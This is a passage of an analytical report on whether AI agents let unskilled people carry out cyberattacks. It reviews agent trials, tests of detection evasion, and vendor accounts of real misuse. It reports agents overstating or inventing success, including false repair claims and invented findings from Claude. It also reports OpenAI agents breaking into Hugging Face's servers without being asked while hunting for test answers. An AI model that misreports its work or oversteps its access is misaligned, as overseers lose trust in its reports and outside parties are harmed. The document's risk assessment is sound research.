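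One of the errors came from a test that passed for the wrong reason. ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in to a system with a default password, because the server had returned the standard code for a successful request. The login had failed, but the server had sent the agent back to the login page, and the code meant only that this page had loaded. A person looking at a screen would have seen immediately that the login had failed, even without security training.

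ARTEMIS often had trouble with graphical interfaces. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious weakness on a machine that they reached through one, and ARTEMIS missed it. The professionals gave up on an older server whose page modern browsers refused to load, but both versions of ARTEMIS, which worked with text commands, found the server's weakness.

Lin and colleagues then gave one version of ARTEMIS hints about four weaknesses that people had found and it had missed. With enough help, it found each at least once. They conclude that it had trouble recognising where a weakness might be, rather than exploiting one. Checking its own work can show an agent that an idea is wrong, but not which good ideas it has missed. The professionals could supply those ideas, but a novice probably could not.

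Some of the other agents also stopped much too soon. One reported that it was finished after less than 20 minutes and another after just under two hours, while the professionals kept finding weaknesses throughout their allotted time. As in the trial by Yu and colleagues, the user would have to know to tell the agents to continue.

The agents had these faults, but they were cheap. The less accurate version of ARTEMIS cost about $18 an hour to run and the more accurate one $59, while a professional tester cost about $60. GPT-6.2 Astra's median bill on Zero Energy was $168, less than the cost of three hours of a professional's time.

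### When an agent's verdict and an outside test disagree

An agent can also be wrong about whether it has finished the job. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) compared agents' claims about repairing weaknesses in software with the results of tests the researchers wrote. A repair had to stop the attack and leave the program's normal functions working.

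In a sample of runs on software with unpublished weaknesses, agents claimed a complete repair 12 times, but nine of those repairs scored less than full marks. On a set of cryptographic tasks, only one of five such claims was wrong. Some of the mistaken agents had run their own tests. One patch passed the agent's local tests but broke something the program was supposed to do, so it scored zero.

These numbers are small, and they come partly from tasks that the agents found very hard. In the five environments with unpublished weaknesses, repairs earned on average only about a fifth of the available marks. Stroebl and colleagues found that a pass is weaker evidence of good work when most of the work is bad, so nine out of 12 is probably not a general error rate for agents' claims.

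Telling the agent to check more carefully made little difference. Heldt and colleagues compared detailed instructions for reviewing a repair with a general request to review it. The scores were the same in eight of nine pairs, and in the ninth the score rose from zero to 0.83 out of 1. A novice who asks an agent to double-check its work may therefore get a better answer, but usually gets the same one. Agents did sometimes correct themselves. In one run, an agent came across three contradictions, acted on them and then passed the relevant checks.

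Tests can also pass on a program that doesn't work. The researchers ran one task's tests on a version of the program that they knew was broken, and seven of them passed. Those seven looked for bad behaviour, and a broken program may show none because it does nothing at all. A separate outside check did reject the broken version, but an agent that relied on the seven tests alone could conclude that it had made the program safe when it had actually broken it.

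Repairs are harder to check than attacks, however, because an attack has to work only once, while a good repair has to hold against attacks that nobody has tried yet. After an agent had stopped the original attack, at least one other attack succeeded in 92 of 524 test intervals, or about 18%. Some of those intervals covered unfinished work, so the figure for final repairs may be different. Because attacks are easier to check, the study's figures probably overstate how often an attacker's agent would be wrong about its own success. It would still sometimes be wrong, as ARTEMIS was when it reported a failed login as a success.

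Agents were also much better at attacking public weaknesses than unpublished ones. The best system successfully attacked 201 of 209 public weaknesses and repaired 178. In the environments with unpublished weaknesses, attacks scored a little over a third of the marks on average. The tasks and scoring differed, so novelty may not explain the whole gap, but the gap is consistent with the view that unskilled attackers gain most where a fix exists and the owner hasn't installed it.

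### Staying hidden

An attack can have its intended effect and still fail because the defenders notice it. Code may run perfectly but set off an alarm that goes to the defender, so the agent can record a success when someone is about to disconnect the machine.

Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra separately on evading detection. Astra, which solved Zero Energy, had an average success rate of 52%, barely above the 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which never solved it. The gains were larger in simulated network attacks, where Astra averaged 100% and Sol 94%, and in finding and exploiting flaws, where Astra averaged 100% and Sol 85%.

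Missing feedback could explain this. A model can practise an attack thousands of times, but it can learn from a failure only if the exercise shows that it failed. Alternatively, the evasion tasks may be harder, or OpenAI may have trained the model less on them. Irregular's figures can't distinguish between these explanations. If missing feedback is the cause, developers could supply it by building exercises with realistic alarms, so this gap may not last.

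A 52% success rate is also high enough to worry about. An extortionist with a hundred possible victims can tolerate failing against half of them, provided that nobody traces the failed attempts. The same agent may be too easy to detect for a state spying on one ministry, which may have to stay hidden for months.

The public tests provide little evidence of how novices' agents would do against alert defenders. In the university test by Lin and colleagues, the IT department knew what was happening and approved suspicious actions that it would normally have blocked. AISI is working on ranges with active defences.

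### Live targets

A loop of trying and checking works best when a failed attempt changes nothing. In a cyber range, researchers can restore the network and let the agent start again, but on a live network every test acts on systems in use. Lin and colleagues warn that even routine scanning can slow services that people depend on, and that some tests can damage data. A member of their team watched each agent throughout and could stop it.

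An attacker may not care about the damage a failed attempt does, but the failure can alert the owner or lead someone to close the opening. Retrying then becomes risky, and checking after each step helps less. A rich attacker can rehearse on a copy of the target, as the makers of Stuxnet reportedly did. An agent could rehearse on ordinary software that anyone can install, but a novice is unlikely to know how a particular organisation has set up its systems.

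This limit is weaker than it sounds, because agents have already got into real systems without rehearsal. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) describes how models from OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Google got into real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means. In the most serious case Heldt and colleagues describe, OpenAI agents with reduced safeguards were looking for the answers to a test and broke into Hugging Face's servers, which nobody had asked them to attack.

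The incident also shows that checking only the final result can miss what an agent did to get it. A novice who uses an agent to attack one company might not learn that it had also entered three others' systems, or left evidence in each. An experienced attacker would be more likely to read the record of the agent's actions and notice.

Defenders have more to lose than attackers from an agent's mistakes on a live system, because the system is theirs. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, warned in September 2026 that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers, and that AI-enabled attacks will probably grow as a result. Martin notes that software makers had issued fixes at record rates over the preceding months, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

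### Physical equipment

AI agents have succeeded at controlling simulated machinery in tests. One of AISI's ranges, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system. The Decoder reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview solved it in three of ten attempts, after every earlier model had failed.

The consultancy Booz Allen went further and tested AI models on real equipment in an isolated laboratory. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) describes eight scenarios in which the models met every objective. They navigated unfamiliar industrial systems, adapted when blocked, and moved physical equipment within minutes. In one case, a model started from a break-in at the edge of the network and reached the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes.

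An agent can check its own work more easily on industrial equipment than on most physical things, because the controllers are computers and many of them report positions, temperatures or pressures within seconds. After sending a command, the agent can often read from the same system whether the machine carried it out.

It is easier to confirm that a machine has moved than that it has been damaged, though. It is much harder to confirm that it has been damaged without the operators realising why, which is what Stuxnet's makers set out to do. A sensor may show that a valve has closed but not what that will do to the plant an hour later. Booz Allen's results are therefore good evidence that an agent can reach and operate unfamiliar equipment, but weaker evidence that an unskilled person could use such an agent to cause a particular kind of physical harm.

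Laboratory biology provides far less of this automatic feedback. An agent can monitor a dish of cells only if somebody has set up instruments that send data to a computer. The agent could analyse an image or a sequencing result, but a person would still have to prepare the sample unless the laboratory had robots that could do it.

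## Reports of real misuse

Most public accounts of criminals and spies using AI come from companies that sell AI models or security services. These accounts describe people with real motives attacking real targets, which no trial can do. But each company sees only part of what happened and usually has to guess how skilled the attacker was.

### The ransomware seller

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) described someone in Britain who sold ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, for $400 to $1,200 a package. In its announcement, Anthropic (2025) called the seller "a cybercriminal with only basic coding skills". The investigators concluded that the seller could not write the difficult parts or fix problems without Claude.

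If Anthropic's analysts were right, the AI did the troubleshooting as well as the coding. This is plausible because a seller can test software on a spare computer. The analysts judged the malware capable and saw it improve as the seller kept asking for changes.

However, Anthropic named no buyers or victims. Advertising a program is easier than writing one that works on a company's network, and the customer would be the first to discover a fault. The case is fairly good evidence that someone with little skill could produce working malware with a 2025 model, but it provides little evidence of how much harm the malware did.

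The judgement about skill is also based on what the seller asked Claude to do. But heavy reliance on AI doesn't prove that someone lacks skill, because programmers often hand over work they could do themselves. The same publication describes a Russian-speaking developer who knew a lot about Windows internals but still relied heavily on Claude to write malware.

There is more direct evidence from a group of North Koreans who took remote programming jobs at Western companies under false identities. Their predecessors had trained for years at elite universities, but these workers apparently could not write basic code or a professional message in English without AI. Anthropic reconstructed some of their questions, including how to use Outlook and what an emoticon meant. The workers still passed interviews and did work that satisfied their employers.

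This was fraud rather than hacking, but it shows one way around the need to check AI output. Colleagues pointed out problems in the workers' code, and the workers could pass those comments back to Claude. Someone working secretly in a laboratory would have no colleagues to review their work.

### The espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. People chose the targets and built software that divided the work among several copies of Claude. Anthropic estimates that Claude then did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

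The company inferred this from the pace and volume of requests, which at times reached several operations per second. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and testing a way into a system, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next step. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting data, and a person spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the results.

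Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported obtaining login details that didn't work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators had to check everything it reported. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The campaign is good evidence for the first premise of the argument, that AI output on hard tasks is sometimes wrong. The skill needed to check the output depended on the error. A false password fails as soon as somebody tries it, so a novice or a simple program could catch that mistake. Recognising that a supposed secret is already public takes a search and some knowledge of the target. The operators were professionals, so the case doesn't show whether a novice would have coped with the errors.

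The short review times suggest that these operators, at least, could manage the checking. But the company chose these examples, and they may leave out time the operators lost on false leads.

Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins. False findings may have contributed to the low number, but many of the targets were large organisations that probably had good defences, and the company was banning the group's accounts while it investigated. The success rate therefore can't be used to measure how much the errors hindered the group.

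Several outside researchers doubted the account. Dan Tentler, the founder of the security company Phobos Group, questioned why Claude would obey these attackers so reliably when other users got refusals and invented answers. Kevin Beaumont, an independent security researcher, criticised the lack of technical indicators, which other companies could have used to check their own records for the same attack. Critics also pointed out that the group had mostly used existing public hacking tools, as Anthropic had acknowledged.

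The later results on cyber ranges make it more plausible that an agent can do this much of an attack, but they came from newer models and cannot confirm what happened in 2025. The 80 to 90% figure is also hard to interpret, because a count of actions gives choosing a target the same weight as one of a thousand routine scans, and an operation that is 90% automated can still fail without the other 10%.

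### False reports to the curl project

The spies validated Claude's findings because false ones were useless to them, but people who sent AI-written security reports to the curl project often didn't validate theirs. curl is a free program for transferring data that runs on a huge number of phones, cars and servers, and the project used to pay for reports of genuine security flaws.

Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, began complaining in early 2024 about long, confidently worded reports of flaws that did not exist. In July 2025 he estimated that about a fifth of that year's submissions were AI-generated junk and that only about one in twenty described a real vulnerability. Several members of a small security team had to read each submission. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026, partly to discourage junk submissions.

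Many of the senders seem to have been unable to tell a real flaw from an invented one. When the developers asked questions, some replied with more AI-written text. But the senders also had little reason to check, because a false report took minutes to produce, a true one could earn a reward, and the developers did the checking. Some senders could probably have tested their claims if mistakes had had consequences for them. The curl case is therefore an imperfect guide to attackers, who have to deal with false findings themselves.

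A skilled person could already get much better results. In September 2025 the security researcher Joshua Rogers sent curl a long list of possible faults he had found with specialised AI tools, which led to about 50 fixes, mostly for ordinary bugs. By the spring of 2026, Stenberg was saying that the junk had mostly stopped, but that the developers were struggling to handle a flood of reports, many of them good.

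Better AI probably explains part of this change, since newer agents can test a suspected flaw before reporting it. Ending the payments may also have driven away careless senders. Both happened within a few months, so it is hard to separate their effects. It is also unclear how many of the good reports came from people who could have judged them without AI. Still, the poor reports of 2025 are no longer a reliable guide to the quality of AI's findings.

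### The firewall attacks

The attacker described in Amazon Web Services' *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) is the closest match to the unskilled attacker in the argument. This Russian-speaking person or small group had low to medium technical skill and was apparently after money. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, they used at least two commercial AI services to help break into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries.

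They got in through firewalls whose login pages were open to the internet and protected only by weak passwords, without exploiting any flaw in the firewalls themselves. They then got deep into several organisations' networks, copied complete sets of login details and targeted the backups. Criminals often do this before demanding a ransom, though AWS reports no ransom demand.

The AI wrote technically accurate instructions, but the attackers struggled when a network differed from the plan. They could not work out why an attempt had failed or think of another approach. The programs the AI wrote for them worked in simple cases but failed in unusual ones. At one point they gave an AI service the full layout of a victim's network and asked how to reach systems they had failed to access. When a target was well defended, they usually moved on to an easier one.

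Their notes record many failures. Like the inexperienced people in the hacking exercises, they could tell that an attempt had failed but not why.

Yet the errors did not stop the campaign, because the attackers didn't need any particular victim. In the ten-step model, a person who cannot fix a step never finishes the job, but these attackers could abandon that job and start another. AWS doesn't say how many targets they tried. If, for illustration, only one in a thousand was weak enough, finding 600 would mean trying 600,000, which is a lot of work for a person but not for a program.

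Some of the failures also had little to do with skill. According to the notes, some systems had already been patched, and others ran versions that the flaws did not affect. An expert could not have exploited those flaws either, but might have found another way in.

The evidence is better than in most cases because it includes failures. The attackers left their plans, notes and stolen data on a publicly readable server, so AWS did not have to infer everything from one company's AI logs. But this carelessness also got them caught, and a more careful attacker with the same tools might not have appeared in any report.

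The attackers may also have struggled because of how they used AI. They seem to have relied on it mainly for plans and programs, and to have handled failures themselves. Two months later, the agent that Sperisen and colleagues tested fixed most of its own problems on RAND's challenges, so someone equally unskilled might now get further.

### The 832 banned accounts

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) summarises an analysis of 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Investigators compared each account's activity with a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. The least skilled users drew on about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled on about 20. The company concludes that the number of techniques is no longer a good indicator of how skilled or dangerous an attacker is.

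There are two reasons to be cautious about this small gap. First, the count includes every technique that people used AI for, even if the technique failed. Second, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) included only accounts with enough detail to classify in its full analysis, so someone who asked two vague questions and gave up would probably have been left out. If most such people were unskilled, leaving them out made the unskilled group look more capable than it was.

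The analysis also has no figures from before AI. Its data can show that skill is a weak sign of danger among these accounts, but not that it used to be a stronger one. Guru and colleagues suggest that a range of 16 techniques might have indicated a mature, well-funded operation five years ago, but they don't measure this.

The danger score runs from 0 to 100 and adds together the person's threat profile, the AI's contribution and the actual or possible harm. Skill is part of the threat profile, so it was removed from the score before the comparison. The correlation between skill and the rest of the score was 0.28, so differences in skill accounted for only about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score.

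This doesn't mean that skill has little effect on whether an attack succeeds. Guru and colleagues state that the score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict success. The score also rises with the AI's contribution. Less skilled people may need more help from the AI, which would raise their scores and weaken the link between skill and score.

The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The analysis acknowledges that better detection may explain some of the rise. The full version describes a subtle shift towards the later, harder stages of an attack within a largely stable pattern, while the shorter summary emphasises the shift. About two thirds of the 832 accounts used AI to write malware, but only 54 (6.5%) used it to move between machines inside a network.

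An unskilled person should have the most trouble with those later stages because they demand the most adaptation. The low number fits that expectation, but some attackers may have completed those stages without AI, and the company may have banned others before they reached them.

### The reports of September 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, goes further than the earlier accounts and includes the heading "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". Google published a similar warning in the same week. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) describes criminals and states using AI to automate and enlarge their attacks. According to CyberInsider, one criminal using a team of AI agents took less than six hours to build and launch a large operation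 for stealing login details.

Google also described agents that troubleshoot their own failures, which the firewall attackers had been unable to do. But a "lesser-resourced" attacker can be an experienced hacker working alone, who can still judge what an AI produces. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* describes the attackers' current advantage as efficiency, which would help an expert as much as a beginner.

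The people in Anthropic's cases mostly seem to have had some skill. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) highlights two Chinese undergraduates whose group found more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in a month. They were studying computing, though, and one had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a hacking job at another.

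In another case, a lone French-speaking activist got into at least 14 of 42 organisations connected with European politics. The activist built several specialised tools and, with Claude's help, exploited an undocumented flaw. Anthropic presents this as AI turning low-level activists into serious threats. But it doesn't say what the activist could do before using AI, so the case is better evidence of what one person can do with AI than of what a beginner can do.

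The case closest to an attack without understanding involves suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and threatens to publish it. They often gave the AI a general goal and let it examine the victim's systems, write programs and try again until it succeeded. Anthropic says such operators may often not understand the systems they are attacking. In one operation, AI agents did nearly all of the work of stealing access credentials for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours. But Anthropic also counts these affiliates among the "advanced" attackers, so they may have had other relevant skills.

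Hallucination was named as an obstacle in November 2025, but it does not appear as one in the hacking cases of September 2026. The operators seem to have left much of the checking to software.

| Operation | What the software checked |
|---|---|
| Espionage linked to Russia | Whether security products detected the group's malware |
| The group that included the undergraduates | Whether an attack worked on a laboratory copy of the product |
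| Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | Whether stolen login details still worked |
| Criminals who moved from hotel-booking sites to AI companies | Whether a reported weakness really gave access |
| The lone activist | Whether findings from different AI models held up |

These checks would catch many of the errors that troubled the spies in 2025, such as passwords that did not work. They are good evidence that attackers can avoid much of the work of verifying AI output in hacking, as the tests of agents suggested. They don't show that the models had stopped making things up. Anthropic had little reason to dwell on false findings in a publication about notable attacks, and it gives no error rates for either year.

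The cyber ranges gave agents very little feedback on whether defenders had noticed them, but the Russian-linked group got some by testing its malware against security products and having agents rebuild whatever the products detected. This works only for products an attacker can obtain, and it can't predict whether a person watching the network will notice something odd. It also took a capable espionage group to set up.

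People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. Anthropic adds that in several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step. More automation made attacks faster and cheaper, but not always more harmful.

Persistent attackers using AI also failed sometimes. The criminals who had moved on to AI companies attacked about thirty of them in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model. They tried more than a dozen approaches, and none worked.

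The hacking cases also did not involve the most capable models available. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its Fable or Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards. A newer edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2026) described attackers as increasingly moving from simple prompts to teams of autonomous agents, so attackers may already be doing more than the September cases show.

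### The biological cases

Anthropic's September publication also contains five cases of possible biological misuse. The company believes it is the first to share this kind of evidence from its own platform. All five cases involve working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant harm.

The first case began when a safety filter blocked a grant application for research that could make a virus more harmful. Investigators traced the application to a service that gave researchers in unsupported countries hidden access to Claude. In the second, a researcher studying bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The filters restricted this person to the company's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help, such as with data analysis and study design.

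In the third case, someone took about an hour to draft a complete grant application with Claude Opus 5 for research on a family of viruses. The last two cases concerned venoms and toxins and had stated medical aims. The filters mostly let this work through because the company designed them to keep novices away from known weapons, not to judge what a specialist intends to do with a new compound.

These cases show that trained scientists want AI for research that could be used for good or harm, and that some will go to considerable trouble to get it. When Claude would refuse a request, the hidden-access service sent it to a competitor's model, so one company's refusals were not always enough to block it. The cases support the concern that trials limited to novices overlook people with some training.

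The cases provide almost no evidence about novices. The scientists could judge Claude's answers themselves, and expert reviewers assess grant applications anyway. The company also chose cases in which the work looked innocent. It regards openly stated malice as a sign that a person isn't very sophisticated, so its selection largely leaves out novices.

The cases also don't show that AI helped anyone make a weapon. Anthropic says they are not evidence that biological threats aided by Claude are imminent. It separately checked 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. However, the company says its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, and that it can no longer say this of its current models.

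### What detected cases leave out

An AI company can see only what happens on its own services. Someone who downloads an open model and runs it at home leaves no record with any company, and Anthropic cannot follow an attacker who switches to another provider. The known cases probably include too many careless attackers, like the firewall attackers, because skilled ones are better at hiding, and too few beginners, because companies ban them after their first clumsy requests. Nobody outside the companies can tell which effect matters more.

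The companies then choose which cases to describe. Anthropic says that its September cases are the most notable and novel it has found, not typical misuse. A case in which a beginner asked for help, got a wrong answer and gave up would be neither notable nor novel. If the need to check AI output limits unskilled attackers, we would expect failures like this, but a collection of striking successes can't show how common they are.

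The companies also have a commercial interest in what they report. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, notes that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public when it published the September cases. Alarming accounts can make a company's models look powerful and its safeguards look necessary, although admitting that criminals use its product is also embarrassing. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) presents the company's findings on autonomous attacks alongside its own AI security product. These interests don't make the accounts false, but outsiders can rarely check them. Accounts that draw on investigations of victims' networks or an attacker's own files are easier to trust than those based only on a company's logs.

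The most serious gap in these reports is that they lack a comparison group. Anthropic tries to estimate uplift, but it can observe only the attacks that used AI. Criminals could buy ready-made ransomware before chatbots existed, and they have long broken into devices with weak passwords. AWS judges that the firewall campaign would once have needed a larger and more skilled team. That is plausible, but it is an expert's estimate rather than a measurement of what the same people would have done without AI.

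Individual cases are most useful for disproving absolute claims. The firewall campaign shows that some people who can't diagnose a failure can still do serious damage with AI. It doesn't show how many such people try, or what share of them succeed. AI companies could partly answer those questions from records they already hold, by publishing how many banned users asked for help with an attack but made no progress, and what stopped them.
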